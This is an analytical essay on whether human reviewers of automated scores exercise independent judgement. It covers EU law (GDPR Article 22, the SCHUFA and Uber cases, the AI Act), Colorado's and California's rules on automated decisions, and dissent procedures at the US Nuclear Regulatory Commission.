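Researchers use heart sounds and mammograms because these cases have right answers. Many ethical questions have no right answer, or at least none that anyone can look up. Reviewers might defer more on these questions because they can never prove the score wrong, or less because people often hold moral convictions more firmly than opinions about a faint murmur. The studies of moral advice discussed with METHAD found both deference and resistance.

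The hiring and lending experiment comes closest to an ethical review, because the professionals had to weigh fairness against profit. But they were choosing applicants for a game with only a few euros at stake. A recruiter who meets the candidate might choose more fairly, or might find it easier to excuse an unfair choice. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that there are still few empirical comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

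Whether reviewers catch a wrong score probably depends more on whether they have independent information than on whether the question is medical or moral. The Parliament Magazine's examples of oversight that worked include people who took control of an autonomous car in danger and British child-welfare experts who corrected bad advice. A driver can see the road, and Allegheny's call workers had heard the caller and could open the file. The heart-sound participants, who did badly, had almost nothing except the recording that the AI was supposedly judging.

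By that reasoning, an ethics reviewer who reads only a summary and a score is in much the same position as the heart-sound participants. The clinical ethicist who advised on the 17-year-old with HIV was in a better position, because the ethicist knew how often staff would have to use force and could have used that fact to reject a program's recommendation to treat him.

An organisation can test its ethics reviewers with planted errors if it uses cases on which almost everyone agrees. A hospital could show its staff a score of 0.8 in favour of giving a blood transfusion to a competent adult who has refused one. METHAD made errors of this kind before its developers corrected it. Staff who accepted the score would not be exercising independent judgement. But the error is easy to catch, so even if staff rejected the score, the hospital would not know how much a score of 0.8 influenced them in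 a case where reasonable ethicists disagree.

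## European law on when a score counts as the decision

An organisation can say that a person makes the final decision even if its reviewers almost always follow the software. In the European Union that claim has legal consequences, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018, generally forbids letting software alone make important decisions about people.

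### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The article is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court reads it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

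There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In effect, human review depends on the person complaining, so it helps only people who know about it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention.

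European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, explains that under the guidelines the intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

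The rule is harder to apply when software only chooses whom to check. Under advice published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, government bodies could select people by risk score without a specific law, as long as an official then judges whether the person should face any consequences. The official must know how the selection works and how it shapes the final decision. In Allegheny County, investigations follow a similar selection, but a family might well regard the investigator's visit itself as a consequence.

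### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It sells these scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

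SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, an argument most vendors of scoring software could make.

OQ's complaint reached a court in Wiesbaden, which found that banks refused consumers loans "in almost all cases" when their scores were too low. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself was therefore a decision under Article 22. The CJEU ruled that it was in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023.

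The judges applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, which satisfied the second condition. The score satisfied the third because lenders drew strongly on it.

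The judges therefore did not have to examine how carefully the bank's staff had worked. If the score plays a determining role, its calculation by software already counts as a decision, even if a loan officer reads every file and signs every letter.

The court also had a practical reason for treating the score as a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, two companies could avoid the law by dividing the work between them. OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything, and the bank could not give one, since a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

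The judgment depends heavily on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding by the German court. It seems to follow that the same score could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores. One refuses 980 of them, while the other looks into the applicants' income and savings and refuses 600. SCHUFA's software scored both groups in the same way, and SCHUFA may not know how either bank uses the scores.

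The CJEU did not set a percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and a percentage alone could mislead because the first bank's officers might have refused the 980 applicants on other evidence. The bank could find out by hiding the score from its officers in a random sample of cases. If they still refused about 98% of the low scorers, the score would make little difference. If they refused 60%, the score would change the outcome for at least 380 of every 1,000 low scorers.

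The ruling does not ban credit scoring, because a country can authorise it through a law that includes the required safeguards. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's existing law qualified, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### What Uber said its reviewers did

Any people who reviewed SCHUFA's scores worked for other companies, but Uber's reviewers were its own employees. Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that the company closed an account only if two employees on its risk team agreed. In March 2021, a court accepted that two people had made the final decision, so the decision was not automated (WageIndicator, *March 2021*).

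The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 for three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules and that its protocols required employees to consider other facts before confirming fraud. On paper this was a strong procedure, because two reviewers had information beyond the score and could reject it.

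Uber lost because it did not show what the reviewers had done or how they had influenced the outcome. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side, and Uber did not make clear the reviewers' qualifications or level of knowledge. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* reports that the reviewers made the decisions remotely, from an office in Krakow, and that the court did not consider their involvement "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber maintained that its process included "meaningful human review".

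The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is imperfect evidence, since a company could decide beforehand and read out a script. But it can produce facts that the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a long detour, and reviewers in the experiments did badly without such facts. A reviewer who studied the file carefully without interviewing the driver could have done equally good work, but would have needed written notes to prove it.

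The court also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions and ruled that trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a court later found Uber had failed to comply, which cost it €584,000 in penalty payments.

Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver whose case a person genuinely reviewed may therefore learn less about the software than a driver dismissed by software alone. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The Austrian approach makes more sense, because an algorithm can supply the main evidence against someone even when a person weighs it honestly.

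### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

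The 2023 judgment depended on the quality of human review. In this case, the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", as its French counterpart, CNIL, put it in *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine therefore does little to clarify how thorough a review must be.

Uber disputes the finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can hurt a driver, because a later review that restores the account doesn't recover the missed fares.

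A class action filed in 2026 would extend Article 22 to decisions that nobody could realistically review one at a time. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation representing drivers alleges that Uber's software unlawfully sets their pay and allocates their rides. In 2023 the appeal court considered Uber's pricing as a whole because successive fares determine a driver's income, even though a single fare hardly affects a driver "significantly". If the foundation wins on this point, Uber will have to rely on one of Article 22's three exceptions or change its system, since it can't have two employees discuss every ride.

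In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the new text would make clear that a company may automate a decision even when a person could have made it. This was still a proposal in August 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly concerns whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also regulates how companies design the software. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to recruit or manage workers, lenders use to assess credit, and public bodies use to decide on benefits.

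In 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before its date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

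Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make human oversight possible. The table lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The ride-hailing examples and the last column are illustrations and do not come from the act.

| The overseer must be able to | At the ride-hailing company | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
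| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that it handles mixed-language messages badly | Reviewers report faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a reassuring score can be wrong | Reviewers catch planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 0.03 is a probability of harm and says nothing about how severe it would be | Reviewers explain sample scores correctly |
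| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Suspend a driver when the screen recommends a warning | Overrides have reasons that hold up later |
| Intervene or stop the system | Switch off the automatic closing of low-scoring reports | Someone has tried it |

Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement would have ruled out Poland's arrangement, in which job-centre advisers could change a category but had little training or time to do so.

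The reference to automation bias is unusual because it concerns a reviewer's thinking. The act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But it only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, and awareness was a weak remedy in the hiring and lending experiment.

The act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, because it requires people to check the result, not just be able to. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Uber's two reviewers show that such a rule still needs evidence of what each person checked.

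### What the logs keep, and for how long

High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and users must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other laws set a different period.

A mistake can take much longer than six months to discover. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the user's account. Allegheny's tool predicts removals over two years, so a county that deleted its logs after six months could not check most of the tool's predictions. OQ complained to the regulator in 2018 and did not win at the CJEU until 2023.

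Organisations need records because the GDPR requires them to be able to show that they followed the law, which Uber struggled to do, but they may not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. They could keep the score, the scorer version and the reviewer's reasons for several years and delete the more intrusive raw data sooner.

The logging rules also leave out much of what an audit trail needs. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, the act does not specifically require a log of the reviewer's reasons or of any disagreement, so a company could log everything its software did and still have no record of dissent.

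The AI Act partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified when the law was still a draft. For many high-risk systems, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affected them, even if a person made the decision.

### Being able to disagree and actually disagreeing

A legislator can require that reviewers have training, an override button and enough authority to use it, but cannot sensibly set a quota of overrides. If a scorer were wrong once in 100 cases and the law required five overrides in those 100 cases, at least four would reject a correct recommendation. Without a quota, however, a reviewer who approves everything may leave the same records as one who examined every case and agreed.

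EDPS defines oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm or making outcomes fairer. An organisation whose well-trained reviewers never improve anything would meet neither definition. But EDPS says that its paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so an organisation could fall short of these definitions without breaking the law.

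EDPS also gives examples of authority that existed in form only. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

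Those two failures need different remedies. The exam advisers lacked the power to intervene, which a law can grant, but the Durham officers already had it. For people in the officers' position, the EDPS recommends confidence scores, a clear rationale for each output, enough time to react, and an interface designed to encourage critical thinking. These are sensible conditions, though in the experiments explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

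The courts have looked at what happened in practice. In SCHUFA they considered what lenders did with low scores, and in the Uber case whether reviewers had heard the driver. Draft guidance that the Dutch regulator issued in 2025 takes a similar approach. According to PPC Land, it would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. That is the right standard, but to enforce it a regulator must know which recommendations were wrong. The organisation is much better placed to find out, through hidden scores, planted errors and later outcomes, but no general rule in Article 22 or Article 14 requires it to use these methods.

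A law could instead make the organisation prove that its reviewer was independent. The Amsterdam appeal court came close to this when it counted Uber's thin explanation against the company. A law would go further if it presumed that any score the reviewer saw influenced the decision, an idea that appears in Colorado's rules.

### Scorers that fall outside the rules

Both laws were written mainly to protect people from decisions made about them, so they cover some ethics scorers much better than others. The table applies to organisations subject to EU law.

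| What the software scores | Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's conduct, for promotion or dismissal | Applies if the score decides or plays a determining role | Apply |
| A patient's treatment | Could apply if doctors draw strongly on the score | May apply if the software is a medical device |
| A user's messages, for a ban | Could apply to an automatic ban with serious effects | Generally do not apply to a company's own moderation |
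| A research paper | Unclear, because it depends on how much a rejection affects the author | Generally do not apply |
| A proposed product | Generally does not apply, because the decision is not about a particular person | Generally do not apply |

An employer could not easily avoid the AI Act by calling its conduct score advisory. The act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence decisions. But the exemption does not cover software that profiles individuals, and a tool that rates workers' reliability or behaviour does profile them.

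Meta's product reviews are at the other extreme. Approving a feature is not a decision about any one person, even though a flawed feature could affect millions, so Article 22 would not give a user the right to have a person reconsider the launch. Other laws may restrict the feature itself, and the GDPR requires an impact assessment for some risky uses of personal data.

The same focus on the person being scored leaves victims of a false negative with little protection. If the ride-hailing company's software suspended a driver without human review, the driver could rely on Article 22. If the software instead closed someone's warning about the driver before anyone read it, the driver might later hurt a different person, who was a passenger. To rely on Article 22, the passenger would have to argue that closing the warning was a decision about them, although they had not yet booked the ride.

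## Colorado's rules on proving that a person decided

Under rules that Colorado's Attorney General adopted in November 2026, if the person making a decision has seen a score about an applicant, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. The company needs evidence to show that it did not. A company in Colorado has this burden from the start, whereas Uber had to show an Amsterdam court what its reviewers had done only after drivers sued.

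### How Colorado replaced its 2024 law

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to KPA, a compliance company, the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April.

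Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law omits the old one's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The new law consists mostly of rights to learn about an automated decision and challenge it.

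The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for decisions about individuals in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law excludes content moderation, so it would not apply to OpenAI's ban on a violent user. It also excludes fraud prevention, so it probably would not have helped the Uber drivers. Most health-care providers are exempt except as employers. The law most clearly covers hiring, including software that scores a candidate's honesty or reliability.

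Even in hiring, the law applies only if the software "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The legislature allowed the Attorney General to clarify this definition by setting presumptions.

### When the state presumes that a score mattered

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter post for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the presumption applies when the employer reviews "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision-maker worked. The examples in the second column are illustrations and do not come from the rule.

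| What the employer can show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the score | Interview notes and marked work samples |
| They had the time reasonably necessary to do so | The number of candidates and the hours spent |
| They had the authority to conduct their own review | A written policy, and earlier decisions that managers let stand |
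| They had the expertise | Training and experience in the job they were filling |
| The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the score | The score next to the outcome |

Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If a manager instead picks whoever the software ranked first and checks nothing more, the employer cannot rebut it.

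Both managers might hire the same person, so the outcome alone would not show which had done the work. A manager who interviewed everyone but kept no notes could have trouble proving it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, writes, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

The condition about time may be the easiest to check. A recruiter who reviews 200 applications in four hours has 72 seconds for each, so notes describing a full independent analysis would be hard to believe. Staney points out that companies bought these tools to help recruiters work faster, and that Colorado now treats the speed as evidence.

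Proof of an independent review does not rule out that the score influenced the decision, as the European hiring and lending experiment showed. A manager who has seen the scores may read the high scorers' work samples more favourably without realising it, and the employer could still produce everything in the table.

If an employer rebuts the presumption, the law no longer applies to the decision, so the applicant has no right under it to an explanation or a human review. At least at first, the employer judges for itself whether the law applies. An applicant who receives no notice may never learn that there was a score, so the presumption will matter mainly if the Attorney General investigates. The presumption also does not settle whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

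### What changed after the August draft

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued by the Attorney General's office in August, proposed two versions of the test and asked the public which to adopt. An output would be *de minimis* under Standard 1 only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, and under Standard 2 if it was not a "substantial factor". If an AI score made up 20% of a candidate's mark and interviews made up the rest, the law would cover the score under Standard 1, but under Standard 2 an employer could argue that the interviews played a much larger role. The law-firm blog Byte Back (2026) concluded that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to escape the law.

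The standards also differed in what could rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, an employer could show that the decision-maker had never seen the output, had recorded an independent judgment before seeing it, or had decided against it. The employer could also show that another documented rule, such as a minimum grade average, had determined the decision. Under Standard 2, the decision-maker reviewing the output needed authority, knowledge of the subject and substantial information besides the output, and the outcome had to be consistent with that information.

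The adopted list takes independent review, authority and expertise from Standard 2 and contrary decisions from Standard 1. It also adds a condition about time, which appeared in neither standard. This is an improvement, because even an otherwise qualified reviewer can do little in 72 seconds.

The presumption also seems to have become broader. Both August versions applied it only when the decision matched the output, but the adopted presumption, as Staney describes it, arises once the employer has reviewed the score. This would remove an oddity in Standard 1, which listed a contrary decision as a rebuttal even though the presumption could not have arisen in that case.

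### A rejected applicant's right to human review

If the law applies and the applicant is rejected, several deadlines follow.

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision and the software's role in it | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information about the software | 15 days |
| Confirm that it has received a request for human review | 10 days |
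| Finish the review | 45 days after the request |

An applicant who hears on the 30th day and asks for a review at once may wait until the 75th day for an answer, and by then the employer has probably hired someone else. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have had companies suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". Suspending the outcome is easier for a landlord who has not yet re-let a flat than for an employer with a vacancy to fill.

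The law itself requires a reviewer to be trained, to have authority to change the decision, and to consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also understand the software's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output, and may not "default to the system output".

The August draft went further and required that, where feasible, the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. It also barred senior managers from steering the review and required the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These conditions address a problem seen at Poland's job centres, where some managers discouraged advisers from overriding the algorithm.

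Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The August version of this ban applied to "ADMT", the law's term for automated decision-making technology, which excludes tools that only summarise, translate or organise information. If the final ban has the same scope, a reviewer could still read an AI summary of the applicant's file. That would be a weakness, because a summary can omit a fact that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

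Companies must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the August draft, whether a review was reasonable depended on factors such as the harm to the person, whether it could be reversed, the cost of the review and the company's size. The company had to prove that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable.

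Two of the draft's examples show how much reviews could vary. In the first, software predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay the rent, partly because of recorded violations of the rental agreement. The tenant sends proof that investigators had cleared the tenant of some of those violations. The reviewer must consider this proof because the software never had it. In the second, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence.

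The second review could show that the software had malfunctioned, but not that it was applying a bad rule. It also fits poorly with the law's requirement to consider primary evidence. It would do little for a customer whose credit score was low because of somebody else's debt, unless the customer also knew to ask for a correction.

### California's test

California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a company uses the output without "human involvement" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

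The table compares the two states for a large employer whose managers understand the scores and have authority to disagree with them.

| What the hiring manager did | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hired the top-ranked candidate and looked at nothing else | The law applies | The rules apply |
| Analysed everything and gave the AI score half the weight | The law applies | The rules probably do not apply |
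| Interviewed everyone, saw the scores and kept notes | The law presumptively applies, but the employer can probably rebut this | The rules do not apply |
| Did the same without keeping notes | The law presumptively applies, and rebuttal is harder | The rules do not apply, though the employer may have trouble proving it |

The main difference is in the second row. In California, a score can carry a lot of weight as long as a person did the analysis. Colorado's law can apply to a score with much less influence than the SCHUFA score, which lenders drew on strongly. In the third row, the states reach much the same result because Colorado's list of rebuttals resembles California's definition of human involvement, but an employer in Colorado must first overcome a presumption.

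California's approach gives companies a strong reason to involve a person, but it also lets them avoid the rules by doing so. Green's objection applies here, since a reviewer with every formal qualification may still miss the software's errors. Colorado's approach has a milder version of the same weakness.

Where California's rules apply, they can give people more than Colorado's do. A company must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include hiring software that only assesses whether candidates can do the job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's law has no minimum size for businesses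 and also applies to non-profit organisations.

### Objections from business and privacy groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that several provisions of a revised October draft went beyond the law (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It asked the state to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard.

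This objection has some merit, because the law requires that an output actually affect the outcome, and seeing a score does not prove that it did. But the legislature expressly allowed the Attorney General to set presumptions, and companies can rebut this one. Companies also hold nearly all the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot know whether a manager read the work samples, so a rule requiring the state to prove influence in every case would favour companies that kept no records.

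The Chamber's complaint about timing is stronger. It asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked for an analysis of compliance costs. The Attorney General's office replied only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind the office. Other business groups made similar requests at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Attorney General adopted the rules 43 days before the law was due to take effect.

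EPIC, the privacy group that criticised Meta's automated reviews, by contrast joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules under this law and a companion law on chatbots. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers had actually considered. Such records would help an applicant with a false entry in their file find out whether the reviewer relied on it.

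### The legal position in December 2026

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made on or after that date. The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November, but as of 3 December they were not yet final, according to Staney.

Staney reports that a court order in xAI's case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. xAI brought the case against the 2024 law, and KPA suggests that the new law has removed its immediate practical effect, but both Mills and Staney describe the suspension as still in force. The suspension does not change when the new law takes effect. A company that does nothing in January is therefore taking a risk, because the judge may rule for the state.

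Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the law gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Disagreement produced for the file

If a decision against the score is evidence of independence, an employer has a reason to make a few such decisions. It loses least by making them between candidates who are almost equally good.

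Suppose an employer has 50 vacancies with 100 applicants each. Software ranks the applicants, and a manager reads only the top two files for each job. For 15 of the jobs, the manager hires the second-ranked applicant. The employer can truthfully say that it departed from the software's top ranking 30% of the time. But nobody read the applications of 4,900 of the 4,950 people it rejected, so about 99% of the rejections were based on the ranking alone.

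The law's wording offers some protection against this, because it defines a consequential decision as one about a particular person. On that reading, hiring the second candidate is evidence that the score did not cause the first candidate's rejection, but it is not evidence about how the candidate ranked 60th was rejected. The Attorney General should insist on this reading, because otherwise an employer could use 15 harmless swaps to help excuse leaving thousands of applications unread.

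An employer with an excellent scorer and careful managers may have the opposite problem of hardly any disagreements to show. It should not have to invent them, and the hiring example suggests that it doesn't, because evidence of the review can be enough. As Allegheny County's records showed, people cannot tell good judgment from bad by the override rate alone.

Standard 2 dealt with this better in one respect, because it depended on whether the outcome was consistent with the other information, not on disagreement itself. A manager could satisfy it by rejecting a high scorer whose work samples were poor, but not by swapping two names at random. An investigator could apply the same idea by checking whether an employer's decisions that contradict the scores cluster among near-ties, and whether the reasons for them cite verifiable facts. Judgments that managers recorded before seeing the scores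 would also help, particularly if they were automatically timestamped.

Employers may be less tempted to fake disagreement because they can accept that the law applies. If 2% of the 4,950 rejected applicants asked for a human review, and each review took an hour at $50, the 99 reviews would cost $4,950. Reading all 5,000 applications independently, at ten minutes each, would take about 833 hours and cost nearly $42,000 at the same rate. Many employers may therefore send the notices and handle the requests instead of trying to prove that their managers ignored the score.

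The August draft created a similar temptation at the review stage, because it treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review had been meaningful. But it also required a record of each review, including the reviewer's identity and training, the times, the evidence available, and whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output. The reviewer had to justify every choice in writing. Agreeing with the output would therefore take as much work as disagreeing, which would have helped the Allegheny call workers who were reluctant to do extra work to override their tool.

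The law requires companies to keep records of their compliance for at least three years, compared with the six-month minimum for logs under the EU's AI Act. But the list in the August draft covered only the reviewer's own reasons. If a colleague disagreed with the reviewer, the company did not have to record or answer the objection.

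## Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator and at NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, and NASA go further than Colorado's August draft. Both have procedures for recording an employee's objection to a decision and sending it to someone senior. People make these safety decisions without a score, but a reviewer who disagrees with software and is overruled has the same problem of getting the objection to somebody who can act on it.

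### Objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues an important document, several of its staff say whether they concur with it. For example, ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to *Fission Stories #194* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns on nuclear safety. Anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft may refuse to concur, unless they are a contractor. The current rules for refusing are in an NRC directive (NRC, 2020).

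An employee who objects to a document is expected to raise the problem with a supervisor first. If that fails, the employee fills in the first part of a form with the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and any alternative. The supervisor comments in the second part and may join the objection. The employee and a coordinator then agree on a summary of the issues, and the coordinator writes the agency's answer in the third part. A senior executive, normally one level above the person who will sign the document, approves that answer.

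The form then goes to everyone whose concurrence the document needs. Colleagues who have already concurred may change their minds after reading it. The signer normally issues the document only after the executive has approved the answer. An employee who objects can therefore delay a decision but can't veto it, and still has to carry out any work that follows from the decision.

This procedure has two gaps. First, the employee gets a written answer only by ticking a box to request one. Otherwise, the executive must sign to confirm that they considered the objection but need not explain why they rejected it. Second, an employee can instead ask to be removed from the list of people who concur. The supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement, but the employee's name is removed from the official copy and nobody fills in a form. This option probably appeals to someone who wants neither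 to approve a document nor to start a dispute over it.

### Objecting to a settled position

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor who thinks it is wrong can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The submission describes the existing position, the alternative and the likely consequences of rejecting it. The submitter also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. NRC (2023) sets these goals for handling it:

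| Step | Who is responsible | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the submission | The programme manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | The programme manager, with both sides | 10 |
| Set up a panel | The same officials, the submitter and the person who will decide | 10 |
| Investigate and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decide | Usually the head of the office that issued the disputed document | 30 |
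| Decide any appeal | The executive director for operations, or the commissioners for offices that report to them | 77 |

The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the submitter may supply. Its chair can't be the submitter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. It must also ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives. This rule is useful because discrediting a colleague is often easier than answering their argument.

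The panel only advises the office head, who makes the decision and must explain it in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Giving the decision to the office head is the weakest point in the design, since the office head may be judging a position that the same office produced. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal, but a contractor can't appeal. The agency doesn't have to set up a new panel for the appeal, and the appeal decision is final. Nobody may file the same objection again without significant new information.

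The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years. It contains the submission, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal, with the office head's reply. The submitter can ask for publication, with or without their name, but managers decide what to release. A submitter who wants confidentiality can have a manager file on their behalf. The procedure does not cover anonymous submissions.

### An inspector's objection at Diablo Canyon

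Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. Studies suggested that nearby faults could shake the site harder than one of the earthquakes assumed in the plant's licence. Peck thought the owner had to show that essential safety equipment would still work. In 2012 he refused to concur with an inspection report on the question, and the NRC issued it anyway.

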